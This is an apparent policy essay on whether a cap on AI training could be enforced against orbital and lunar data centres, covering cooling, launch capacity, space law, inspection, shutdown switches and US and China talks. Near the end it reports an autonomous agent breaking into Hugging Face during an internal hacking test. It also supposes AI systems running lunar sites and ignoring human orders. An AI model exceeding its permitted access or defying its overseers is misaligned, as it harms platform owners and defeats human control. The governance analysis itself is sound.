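Data centres on Earth pass their heat to air or water. A satellite can only radiate it away, as infrared light. In watts per square metre, a surface radiates

P = εσT⁴

where T is its temperature above absolute zero, ε measures how well the surface emits heat and σ is a physical constant. Because of the fourth power, a slightly warmer radiator gets rid of much more heat. After subtracting what it absorbs from the Sun and the Earth, Forethought calculates that a panel radiating from both sides sheds 633 watts per square metre at 20°C and 866 at 40°C.

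In a Brookings Institution commentary, *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, Tokos (2026) doubts that large orbital data centres can be cooled. Tokos cites a calculation that one would need about 200,000 square metres (2.15 million square feet) of radiators. By Forethought's figures, that area would cool roughly 126 megawatts of computing, so the calculation doesn't contradict Forethought's physics. With the heavier of Forethought's two designs, the radiators would weigh about 720 tonnes, or five Starship cargoes. SpaceX would divide them among hundreds of satellites.

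A better reason for doubt is that nobody has flown radiators this light on such a scale. The radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts of heat per kilogram, while Forethought assumes at least 170. If engineers could not improve on the station's design, a gigawatt in orbit would cost over $8 billion more at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, or $3.5 billion more at $100.

SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a filing to the FCC, presents radiative cooling as an advantage of orbit. But SpaceX's first design looks ambitious. Schock gives the radiator's area as 110 square metres, so it would have to shed nearly 1,400 watts per square metre at full power. By Forethought's formula, a panel radiating from both sides would need to be at about 73°C to do this, which is above the 40 to 60°C that Forethought considers the practical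 limit for the coolant. SpaceX may plan to run its chips hotter than Forethought assumes or to use full power only briefly.

A commenter on the Forum corrected the formula, which had underestimated the heat a radiator absorbs from the Earth. The corrected result at 20°C was 522 watts per square metre. The paper's author replied that this would raise the total cost by about 1%. The commenter also thought Forethought had greatly overestimated the cost of cooling on Earth, at $2.5 to $3 billion per gigawatt when one study put it closer to $0.7 billion. This difference matters more because it could cancel the entire $1.8 billion cost advantage that orbit has over the cheapest option on Earth at a launch price of $100 per kilogram. The commenter still agreed with Forethought that cooling would not rule out orbital data centres.

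### Chips that nobody can replace

Technicians on Earth replace broken chips every day. In orbit a broken chip stays broken, and its share of the solar panels and radiators goes to waste. Based on failures in one of Meta's clusters, Forethought assumes that 9% of the chips fail each year. Over five years the loss is

1 − (1 − 0.09)⁵ ≈ 38%

Forethought therefore adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips. The true rate could be higher because chips in orbit also face radiation, or lower because there is no dust or humidity.

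Chip failures are a much smaller problem for a single training run. At a failure rate of 9% a year, a cluster of 29,000 H100s would lose about 2.5% of its chips, or about 740, during a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP. The software would have to work around a failure about every three hours, but a few spare chips in each satellite would make up for most of the loss. Failures matter more to a company selling computing for five years than to a government that needs one model.

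Radiation also flips bits in a chip's memory. Error-correcting codes repair nearly all of these errors, and Forethought estimates that 0.01 to 0.1 per chip each year would go uncorrected. At that rate, the same 100-day run would have between 80 and 800 uncorrected errors. These could corrupt the model's weights, but developers already save copies of a model regularly and can return to an earlier one. Google has tested its TPU chips in a proton beam and found no permanent faults at about 20 times the radiation dose they would receive in five years at 550 km.

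### Why slow links favour inference

Satellites are well suited to running a trained model, because a question and its answer take up a few kilobytes and each satellite can serve its own users without exchanging data with the others.

Ordinary training needs far more traffic. If a model has 100 billion parameters and the correction to each takes up two bytes, a full set of corrections is 200 gigabytes. Today's satellite laser links carry between 1 and 100 gigabits per second over thousands of kilometres, so even the fastest would take 16 seconds to send one set. A training step in a data centre may last only a few seconds, so the satellites would be idle most of the time.

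Google wants to shorten the distances by flying Suncatcher's satellites within about a kilometre of one another. It suggests that each pair of laser terminals could then carry one or two terabits per second. At two terabits per second, the same corrections would take 0.8 seconds. A large run would need many such links working at once, and the satellites would have to hold a dense formation while pointing their lasers precisely.

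Starcloud would avoid the problem by docking modules of about 40 megawatts to one structure and connecting them with cables. Each module could power 29,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days without exchanging data with other modules. But nobody has assembled anything like this in space, and Forethought regards it as a longer-term prospect than separate satellites.

Developers might also train on satellites with today's links by exchanging corrections only every 38 minutes, as the sites that trained INTELLECT-1 did. A 16-second transfer would then waste less than 1% of the time, if each satellite could hold the whole model. But training with more copies of the model usually wastes more computation. If the chips were no more efficient than H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would need about 270 satellites of Starmind's first design, each with its own copy. Forethought expects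 that satellites without fast links may be limited to inference and "loosely coupled workloads", which include this kind of training.

In reinforcement learning, satellites could generate a model's attempts at problems and send them to a data centre on the ground, which would adjust the model's weights and send back the new version. Satellites that seemed to serve only inference could therefore be doing much of the computing for a training run.

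### How much computing could reach orbit

Forethought describes a slow and a fast scenario to suggest the range of possible outcomes.

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX can reuse Starship rapidly | Mid-2030 | 2027 |
| Starships available | 18 in 2031 | At least 48 by early 2028 |
| Time between flights of one Starship | 6 days | 1 day |
| Launches per year | 1,095 | More than 10,000 |
| Computing in orbit | About 4 gigawatts, launched during 2031 | Up to 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030 |

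In the slow scenario, orbital computing would still be negligible compared with the roughly 100 gigawatts of data centres that forecasters expect companies to build on Earth by 2030. Forethought thinks orbit is unlikely to hold a meaningful share of the world's compute before 2030, but could host much or even most of the new capacity added during the 2030s. This assumes that AI does not transform the economy first. Chip production may limit the growth of orbital computing more than the number of rockets does.

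Both scenarios also need new permissions. American regulators currently allow 145 Starship launches a year, enough for about half a gigawatt.

Some readers think even the slow scenario is too fast. One reader of Forethought's newsletter saw a less than 5% chance of either launch costs of $100 per kilogram or daily Starship launches by 2032. A commenter on the Forum thought that 10,000 launches a year by 2028 left no room for setbacks, and noted that a rival company that lost its only launch pad was expected to be delayed by a full year.

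Tokos is more suspicious of the companies' motives. SpaceX featured orbital data centres prominently when it sold shares to the public in June 2026, and Tokos warns that the "illusion of a solution" could justify a high share price without any proof that the idea works. Investors' enthusiasm is poor evidence that it does. But the doubts Tokos raises about cooling and maintenance are mostly about cost. Forethought tries to answer them with figures, and cheaper launches would make all of them less serious.

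### Starship since May 2026

Starship had never reached orbit when Forethought made its estimates. It did so in late September and released a new generation of Starlink communication satellites, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Reaches Orbit, Deploys Next-Gen Starlinks* (2026). This is the first step in Forethought's fast scenario, and SpaceX took it within the year the scenario requires.

On the next flight, on 13 November, the ship released 26 more Starlink satellites, but SpaceX called off its attempt to catch the returning booster, which came down offshore (Boyle, 2026, *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake*). After the ship had spent 22.5 hours in orbit, the launch tower's mechanical arms caught it, the first time SpaceX had caught a Starship returning from orbit (Boyle, 2026, *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*).

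Musk has called a reusable heat shield the biggest remaining problem, so catching the ship is a large step towards reusing it. Greenwood (2026), in *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*, cautions that the catch does not show that the ship can fly again immediately, since engineers must first examine its heat shield and engines. Gene (2026), in *Elon Musk is already planning a bigger Starship*, says the ship might fly within weeks. Forethought's figure of $93 per kilogram requires each ship and booster to fly ten times, with little repair between flights.

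The progress makes the slow scenario's date of mid-2030 for rapid reuse seem less optimistic than its critics suggest. It is weaker evidence about the fast scenario, in which SpaceX would have to go from two orbital flights in 2026 to more than 10,000 in 2028. Musk told investors in August that he expected SpaceX to be launching at least once a day in about a year, according to a Chinese transcript of the call (瓦砾村夫, 2026, *SpaceX首次财报电话会议万字实录*). One launch a day would be only about a thirtieth of the fast scenario's rate for 2028.

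Other countries are further behind. Forethought does not expect China's Long March 9, designed to lift 150 tonnes, to fly before 2030 to 2033.

### How little a forbidden run would need

Orbital data centres could matter to a ban long before they held a meaningful share of the world's compute. The slow scenario's 4 gigawatts would power a hundred simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each, if the satellites had fast enough links.

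A rich state determined to evade a ban could afford to launch the computing for a training run even at the present price of $1,500 per kilogram. By Forethought's figures, a megawatt of orbital computing weighs about 41 tonnes, so the 40 megawatts needed for one such run would weigh about 1,600 tonnes and cost about $2.5 billion to launch.

Finding enough rockets would be harder. Musk told investors that Falcon rockets lift about 2,500 tonnes a year and the rest of the world's rockets about 300. The cluster would use two-thirds of Falcon's yearly capacity, or more than five years of everyone else's. Until Starship or a similar rocket flies regularly, only SpaceX could launch such a cluster within a year, and it could hardly do so unnoticed.

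The draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times lower, so three satellites of Starmind's first design could reach it in 100 days, even with chips no more efficient than H100s. A single satellite running at full power could reach it in about nine months, and slow links to other satellites would not matter because all its chips would be in the same rack. Under that cap, orbital training could become a problem as soon as the first working prototype flies, perhaps in 2027.

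## Who can inspect or shut down computers in orbit or on the Moon?

The country that registers a satellite keeps legal authority over it wherever it goes, much as with a ship, so an American data centre in orbit is still subject to American rules. Enforcing those rules is harder than on Earth, because officials can't walk into a satellite or cut off its power. In practice, governments can control orbital computing mostly through what its owners still need on Earth, such as chips, rockets and ground stations, and they would have to set up some of that control before launch.

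### Is space beyond the law?

In JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), Vishal Sharma, who writes on AI governance and privacy law, argues that a regulator cannot board an orbital server and a court cannot seize one. He calls such computers "Legal Ghost Ships" that no democratic audit or subpoena can reach.

The main source of space law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article II forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but other articles put every satellite under some government's authority.

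Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. Private activities need "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party", so a government that licensed a satellite and then ignored it would be breaking the treaty. Dempsey explains in *National Laws Governing Commercial Space Activities* that a growing number of states have passed licensing laws to meet such duties. But Article VI only requires governments to make companies obey the treaty, which has no rules about computing. A limit on AI training in orbit would have to come from national law or a new agreement.

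Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a space object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it. Congress could therefore forbid large training runs on any satellite in the American registry and require the owners to accept monitoring. The registry itself would be of little use to inspectors, because a separate convention on registration requires countries to report the date and place of launch, the basic orbit and the satellite's "general function", but not the number of chips on board.

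Article VII makes a country liable for damage caused by a space object if it launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. Lawyers call each such country a launching state. According to Orbital Radar's *Space Policy & Regulation*, a launching state must pay for any damage on Earth, but must pay for damage in space only if it was at fault. The space lawyer von der Dunk adds in *Towards 'Flags of Convenience' in Space?* (2012) that this liability is in principle unlimited.

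However, liability applies only if the damage comes from the space object "or its component parts". That covers a satellite that falls on a house, but it is hard to apply if someone trains an AI model on a satellite and the model later does harm through computers on the ground. Liability therefore gives governments a good reason to prevent collisions but much less reason to care what the chips are calculating.

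Sharma is right that nobody can board these satellites, and the Outer Space Treaty has no court or inspectors. But he also accepts that the United States keeps jurisdiction over SpaceX's hardware, so the satellites are hardly in a legal vacuum. His complaint is stronger from other governments' point of view. *In space, everyone can hear you stream* (LaRivee and Petit, 2026) likewise finds that states answer for the satellites their companies launch, while no international framework covers the data on board. China would need American consent to inspect an American satellite, just as it would to inspect a data centre in Texas.

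### Lenient registration

Many shipowners legally avoid strict rules by registering their ships in countries with low fees and weak safety and labour standards, a practice known as using a flag of convenience. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas was meant to stop this by requiring a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag, and a 1982 convention added detailed duties such as regular surveys. Von der Dunk concludes that the problem persists, although nobody can tell how many accidents the rules have prevented.

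Space law has no such requirement, but a satellite's owner has less choice of where to register than a shipowner does. Only a launching state can register a satellite, and if there are several, they decide among themselves which one does. Suppose a permissive country procures a launch from Texas. Both that country and the United States would be launching states, so the permissive country could register the satellite only if the United States agreed, and the United States would remain liable for damage. An owner who wants to register in a lenient country therefore needs to launch from a country that is also lenient or doesn't object.

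In 2012, von der Dunk found no flags of convenience in space and thought that liability would discourage them. A government that caps how much companies must repay it for damage has to pay the rest itself, so registering careless operators would mean taking a large risk for small fees. The United States had such a cap, and the highest he found in an American licence was $261 million. He still expected the risk of flags of convenience to grow as more countries and companies entered the business. Sea Launch, which launched rockets from a floating platform, had originally registered its platform and control ship in Liberia. He proposed copying the genuine-link rule into space law before any country had profits from flags of convenience to defend.

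His reassurance is weaker for AI, because a forbidden training run doesn't cause collisions or leave debris. A country could hold satellite owners to high safety standards, avoid nearly all the liability, and still let them train any AI system they liked.

Satellite owners may already be seeking radio licences in countries with lighter rules. In *Flagging Out*, Cummings (2024) set out to compare the countries where satellites on recent shared launches were registered with the countries that licensed them to transmit. She argues that companies use foreign licences to avoid burdens at home, which may leave several states with authority over different parts of one satellite.

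Ownership can also change after launch. In a McGill University thesis, Dasgupta warns that selling a satellite in orbit to an owner in another country raises serious questions about registration and liability. If SpaceX sold 300 satellites to a company in a permissive country, the United States would still have legal authority over them, but the buyer would send the commands.

### Owners and customers on the ground

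In 2026, readers of Forethought's paper on orbital data centres disagreed about how much being in orbit would protect an operator from governments. One argued that the operator could do business with anyone on Earth and be stopped only by a military strike. Another replied that governments could fine or sanction the company and prosecute the people who run it.

A reader who had spent half a lifetime at sea was not convinced. Shipping companies in trouble with one flag state move to another, and poor countries compete for their fees. Even a willing flag state can do little to find out what happens on a ship thousands of miles away, and the reader doubted that Bermuda would develop ways to detect illegal activity inside an American company's satellite.

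Other countries have more leverage over a data centre in space than over a ship that dumps fuel in mid-ocean, because the data centre is useful only if it communicates with Earth. They could complain to the country that registered it or cut the connection. These measures work well against a company that sells answers to millions of customers, but less well against a single training run, because the owner could load the data before launch and would need to send down only the finished model. One fast laser link to a friendly ground station could deliver a model with 100 billion parameters in about 16 seconds.

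Governments would then have to act against the owner before the run finished. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) describes data centre operators as "hooks" through which a government can reach computers abroad, but cautions that claiming jurisdiction does not always give a government control. The lawyer Giannoni-Crystal (2026), in *Will In-Space Data Centers Take Privacy Laws Beyond Earth?*, gives an example on Earth, where Italy's privacy regulator ordered the Chinese chatbot service DeepSeek to suspend its processing in 2025. The app disappeared from app stores, but DeepSeek had no presence in the European Union and its website stayed accessible.

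Giannoni-Crystal expects orbital operators to keep ground stations, assets or customers in some country for the near future, which would give at least that country's regulators a way to act against them. If satellites came to rely on one another instead of the ground, operators might be able to operate without ties to any country, and enforcement would need new legal tools.

### Seven points of control

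The table lists the ways a government could restrict computing in orbit, from the factory onwards.

| Point of control | Who holds it | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Countries that make chips and chip-making machines | Before launch |
| Launch licence | The launch country, and sometimes the operator's own | Before launch |
| Radio spectrum | National regulators, such as the FCC | Before and after |
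| Ground stations | Host countries and owners of relay networks | After launch |
| The company | Countries where it has staff, assets or customers | Before and after |
| Built-in shutdown system | Whoever holds the keys | Installed before, used after |
| Physical interference | A few military powers | After launch |

One part of a chip registry is easier to keep for chips in orbit. Nobody can remove chips from a satellite and sell them, so inspectors who recorded the chips before launch would know the satellite's maximum computing power. If governments stopped supplying chips for new satellites, orbital computing would disappear within about five years, and nobody would have to attack the satellites.

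**Launch licences.** Forethought and Leicht estimate that a gigawatt of orbital computing would take about 250 to 270 Starship launches. As of May 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed 145 a year, so the launches would take nearly two years even if the rockets carried nothing else. No country could hide that many launches of the world's largest rocket.

However, counting launches does not show what each rocket carries. At 4 megawatts per launch, one Starship could carry about 27 satellites of Starmind's first design, and three of them could reach the draft treaty's cap in 100 days. Inspectors would have to check the satellites before launch, while they can still physically examine the chips. With 145 such launches a year, they would have to check about 11 satellites a day. In Forethought's fast scenario, with 10,000 launches a year, they would have to check more than 700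 a day, so they would probably have to work in the satellite factories and examine samples.

American policy has been moving towards fewer checks on launches. Two executive orders in 2025 directed agencies to speed up or drop environmental reviews for them. A government that wanted to enforce a training cap would have to add a new kind of review.

The FCC's approval of SpaceX's Starmind satellites covers the radio links used to command them, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats* (2026). SpaceX must also report twice a year how many satellites it has deployed, how many have communicated with Earth and how many it has removed from operation. These reports provide a basic public count of orbital data centres, although Newsweek mentions no duty to report chips or training runs.

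The FCC could set stricter conditions on communications. The FCC (2026) allowed Reflect Orbital's Earendil-1 satellite to exchange signals with the ground only while it was in view of listed ground stations. Under a similar condition on an orbital data centre, inspectors would know where to watch. Rules about training would probably need a new law. According to Akin Gump's *Space Law, Regulation and Policy Update* (2026), an order in July focused the FCC's oversight on spectrum, interference, national security and debris. When it approved Starmind, the FCC said that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction (*FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*).

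An operator with a foreign licence might still be able to serve the American market. Under rules from 1997, satellite systems licensed by any member of the World Trade Organization can serve American customers with little difficulty, according to the International Center for Law & Economics (2026). Cooley's *FCC's Space Bureau Reassesses Satellite Market Access Reciprocity* (2026) reports that the FCC is reconsidering this policy because other countries may treat American operators unfairly. A government enforcing a ban could refuse market access to satellites from any country without a training cap.

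A host country can order a ground station to stop sending commands or receiving data. An intruder can also disrupt a satellite service without touching the satellite. In 2022, an attack through the ground equipment of the satellite company Viasat disabled thousands of modems across Europe.

Satellites can pass messages to one another, so an operator that lost one ground station might use another country's. In March 2026 the FCC proposed letting licensed satellites use links between satellites for commands and data in new kinds of space operations, according to DLA Piper (2026). *Starcloud has ordered Starlink lasers for a network of orbital data centers* reports that Starcloud has ordered laser terminals from SpaceX's Starlink network and plans to launch on SpaceX rockets. SpaceX, and through it the American government, could gain considerable power over the satellites of SpaceX's competitors.

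Governments have already controlled satellites after launch by pressuring the companies that own them. The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* reports that during the conflict between the United States and Iran, commercial operators stopped selling pictures of the region because the American government pressed them to. The operators had far more to lose by defying the government than by giving up some sales, which might not be true of a company that expected to gain a superintelligence.

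Leicht wants every orbital data centre to have a built-in shutdown system, and Sharma proposes hardware that would prove compliance from a distance. Such devices may work better in orbit than on the ground, because owners can spend months attacking a chip's security in a laboratory on Earth but cannot open a satellite once it is in space. The remaining risks are tampering before launch, flaws in the software and theft of the cryptographic keys. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the system at the factory and make sure nobody altered it on the way to the rocket.

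The dead man's switch that Leicht suggests would also make it possible to shut the chips down by jamming, because they would stop running when they lost the signal. Without the switch, jamming blocks messages but the computers keep running. It is also unreliable. According to Forethought, Iranian jamming in 2026 made Starlink lose more than 80% of its data, until SpaceX cut the loss to about 10% in some areas. With the switch, a government enforcing a ban could stop a satellite without destroying it, but so could any enemy with a good jammer. Designers could let the chips run for several days without a signal, but this would also let a violator keep computing for several days after jamming began.

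### Easy to see and hard to visit

Nobody can hide an orbital data centre in a warehouse or under a mountain. Governments and companies were already tracking more than 24,000 objects in low Earth orbit in 2025, according to The Space Review, and a Starmind satellite would be about as long as a large airliner.

A satellite's solar panels limit how much computing it can do. According to Forethought, SpaceX's latest Starlink satellites get about 50 kilowatts from 257 square metres of panels. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take 40 megawatts, which would require some 204,000 square metres of panels, the area of nearly 30 football pitches. Observers could measure the panels to estimate a satellite's power, much as Epoch AI counts cooling fans at data centres on the ground. Since a satellite must radiate away its heat, infrared telescopes might also show how much power it was using.

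Neither method would reveal whether the chips were training a model or answering questions. A training run at the draft treaty's cap needs only 0.4 megawatts, which eight of those Starlink satellites could supply. If a government secretly replaced most of the radio equipment in eight satellites with AI chips, those satellites might be hard to pick out among the more than 11,000 SpaceX has in orbit. Watching satellites in orbit could support a loose cap, but a strict one would depend on inspecting them before launch.

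A spacecraft can visit a satellite. In 2022 China's Shijian-21 docked with a dead navigation satellite and towed it to an unused orbit. China, Russia and the United States are developing craft that can approach others to inspect or disable them. But each visit takes fuel and careful manoeuvring, and would reveal little about the satellite's software. Forethought thinks designers could leave out docking ports and data connections, mainly to prevent theft.

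Some methods for supervising chips on Earth would still work in space. Owners could send samples of their saved work to Earth for inspectors to repeat, and engineers could install sealed power meters before launch. But if a meter failed or gave a suspicious reading, nobody could go and look at it.

The Outer Space Treaty gives foreign inspectors little help. Article X requires states to consider requests to observe the flight of their space objects, but the countries involved must agree on the conditions, and the article creates no right to see inside the objects. Article IV bans states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit. That ban is a precedent for banning large AI clusters there, but Article IV has no procedure for inspecting satellites.

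### Destroying satellites

If every other control failed, a government could attack an orbital data centre. One of Forethought's readers argued that these data centres are more vulnerable to attack than castles, because their owners can't reinforce or easily repair them. Nobody works on board, so an attack need not kill anyone, and the political consequences might be less severe than for bombing a building.

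Debris is a serious objection to destroying a data centre in orbit. The pieces of a shattered satellite keep moving at orbital speed and can stay up for decades, damaging other satellites and creating more debris. Companies want to put data centres in the orbits with the most sunlight, which are already among the most cluttered. An attack could threaten weather forecasting, navigation and disaster response for years, including in countries with no part in the dispute, according to a commentary for Australia's Lowy Institute. The states most likely to enforce a ban, led by the United States, also have the most satellites to lose. A country with few satellites could threaten to release debris with much less fear of the result.

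Missiles would be an expensive way to stop a large constellation. Forethought estimates that each missile costs tens of millions of dollars, more than replacing a typical satellite. A training run of 10^26 FLOP might use about 270 Starmind satellites. At an assumed $30 million per missile, hitting them all would cost about $8 billion. If each satellite held its own copy of the model, destroying half of the satellites might only slow the run.

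Microwave weapons could damage a satellite's electronics without breaking it up, and US intelligence agencies believe China is developing them. A spacecraft might also turn a satellite's solar panels away from the Sun. Forethought expects the defender to have the advantage against such attacks, because the attacker must disable satellites one at a time while the owner launches replacements in batches. The defender loses that advantage if a coalition also controls the launch sites. Close-range weapons would therefore be most useful for enforcing a ban against an owner who has only a few satellites and can't replace them.

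A nuclear explosion in space could disable many satellites at once, but it would harm every country's satellites and clearly violate the Outer Space Treaty.

Any attack could also start a war. According to the Lowy Institute commentary, a government might see the loss of a data centre as the start of an attack on all its satellites, including those its armed forces rely on. The United States stopped testing missiles against satellites in 2022, but wider talks on limiting such weapons have made little progress.

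### The Moon

The Outer Space Treaty gives inspectors far more access on the Moon (Article XII) than in orbit (Article X). Article XII opens all stations, installations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon to representatives of other member states "on a basis of reciprocity". Visitors must give reasonable notice so that both sides can prepare and avoid disrupting the site.

In practice, the right to visit would be hard to use. Only a handful of countries have landed anything on the Moon, and an owner would have plenty of time to delete files before visitors arrived. Article XII also doesn't define reciprocity, so a host might turn away a country that had no lunar station to open in return. It doesn't give visitors a right to examine software either. An AI treaty could build on Article XII, but would still need monitoring equipment installed on Earth.

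A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back. That delay would annoy people on Earth using a chatbot run from the Moon, but it would hardly affect a training run that takes place entirely there. It also makes a chip's location harder to verify, because the owner of a chip on Earth could delay its responses by 2.6 seconds and claim that it was on the Moon. Inspectors would have to match each claim to a recorded launch.

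Very little computing has reached the Moon so far. Giannoni-Crystal reports that the company Lonestar sent a prototype data centre there in early 2025, and that NASA is considering data centres for its planned lunar bases. A large site could not easily rely on solar power, because the lunar night lasts about two weeks away from the poles. To keep a 40-megawatt cluster running through it, batteries would have to store about 14 gigawatt-hours. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, they would weigh about 70,000 tonnes, more than 40 times as much as the same cluster in orbit. The owner would have to use a nuclear reactor, build at one of the few polar sites with nearly constant sunlight, or shut the cluster down every night.

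For now, a lunar data centre would depend entirely on chips, equipment and rockets from Earth, so governments could prevent it more easily than one in orbit. SpaceX and xAI want to reduce that dependence. Space Coast Daily's *SpaceX Acquires xAI to Build and Launch Space-Based Massive Solar-Powered Orbital Data* (2026) describes their plan to build factories on the Moon that would make satellites from lunar materials and send them farther into space.

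Lunar factories would weaken launch controls even if they made only frames, solar panels and radiators. An H100 card weighs about 1.2 kilograms, so the roughly 700 cards in a megawatt of computing weigh less than a tonne, while the whole system in orbit weighs about 41 tonnes. If the Moon supplied everything else, one 100-tonne cargo could bring more than 80,000 cards, enough for two simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. Launch counts would then be a poor measure of computing capacity, but governments could still control the chips.

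Governments would lose that control once lunar factories could make advanced chips and replace their own machines without supplies from Earth. This is much harder than making solar panels, since no country now makes the most advanced chips without foreign equipment or materials. Courts might still be able to control the site through its owners and staff, unless AI systems ran it and ignored their orders. One of Forethought's readers commented that if AI development had become that independent of people on Earth, regulation would probably fail whether or not any computers were in space. A lunar industry that needed no people would require AI far beyond today's, so a ban would probably have failed before anyone could build it.

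It would also be less clear which country has legal authority over a computer made from lunar material that never leaves the Moon. Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty gives authority over an object "launched into outer space" to the country that registered it, but such a computer may not count as launched. Article VI would still make governments responsible for their companies' activities there.

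Sharma expects lunar settlements to depend on AI in orbit for oxygen and navigation. Shutting down those computers could kill people, so any settlement would need a separate life-support system before governments could safely use a shutdown switch.

| | Earth | Orbit | Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Large sites are easy to find; a server room is not | Launches and solar panels are visible, but the use of the chips is not | Launches reveal the cargo's destination, but count for less if factories there make most of the equipment |
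| Inspection | Officials can enter if the host country agrees | Officials can visit before launch, then must rely on remote monitoring | Article XII allows visits, but few countries could make them |
| Legal authority | The country where the site stands, and the company's home country | The State of registry, and the company's home country | As in orbit, but unclear for computers made from lunar material |
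| Shutdown | Officials can cut the power or enter the building | The operator can send a command, or a built-in system can stop the chips | As in orbit, but a shutdown could endanger people living there |
| Use of force | Possible with ordinary weapons, but may kill people and start a war | Possible for a few powers, but may create debris and start a war | Very difficult, and Article IV forbids military bases and weapons tests there |

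## Would governments adopt such a ban and keep to it?

By December 2026 no country had banned AI training above a given size. Existing legal thresholds only determine which developers must report on their models and manage the risks. A worldwide ban would need at least the United States and China to take part. Their leaders have agreed to talk about AI, tell each other about incidents and keep humans involved in military decisions.

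### Bills and pledges in Washington

The bill closest to a rule about location is the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026. According to The Space Review, it would halt construction of new AI data centres until "strong national safeguards" are in place. Existing sites could keep working, so the moratorium would slow the growth of American computing but still let companies train very large models on the chips they have. For example, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis could perform 10^26 FLOP in under three days if all its chips worked on one training run.

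The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House in July, deals with finished systems. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) lists loss of control as one emergency that would justify such an order. A company could be fined $2 million a day for lacking the required switch and $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order.

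The bill covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would therefore not cover a secret project with no customers. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, $100 million pays for about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, some sixty times the draft treaty's cap. As computing gets cheaper, the same sum will buy a larger run, so the bill's threshold in FLOP would rise over the years in which a training cap would have to fall.

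Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent was taking part in an internal test of hacking skills, and one of the models was unreleased. The bill might not have covered this incident, because it excludes incidents that begin in structured tests and systems that nobody sells.

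In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, he will have more influence in January, when Democrats take control of the House and he becomes its fourth-ranking Democrat.

As introduced, another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a version that would let stronger state laws stand, but had not yet released the text.

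President Trump has preferred a voluntary approach. In late September, leaders of the biggest AI companies signed his Joint Commitment On Frontier Responsibilities, a "morally binding" promise to use internal controls and outside auditors to make sure their models behave as intended. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of a penalty for breaking it. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Trump also used the occasion to support more data centres, saying communities should oppose them only if they want to "end up being backwards and poor".

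He also ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". Because official American usage now applies the term to every chatbot, anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence has another reason to define it in FLOP.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They were expected to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The table lists what the two governments have agreed about AI, starting with a pledge Xi made with President Biden.

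| Date | Agreement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | AI should not control nuclear weapons | How either side could check |
| September 2026 | A regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Whether it will lead to any limits |
| September 2026 | A channel for communicating about AI incidents | What counts as an incident |
| November 2026 | Humans must be involved in major military actions that use AI | How the pledge would work |
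| November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" for AI | What the guardrails are |

The September agreements came from Xi's state visit to Washington. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the White House announced both agreements and said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, confirmed the agreements in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) but still called the technology AI. The next round of talks was due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

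The pledge on military decisions is known mainly from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described it on television after the Shenzhen meeting (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The guardrails are even vaguer. Trump said he and Xi "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

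None of these agreements limits training, and the Trump administration opposes going much further. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump said he would not allow strong regulations that aim to control or suppress the technology.

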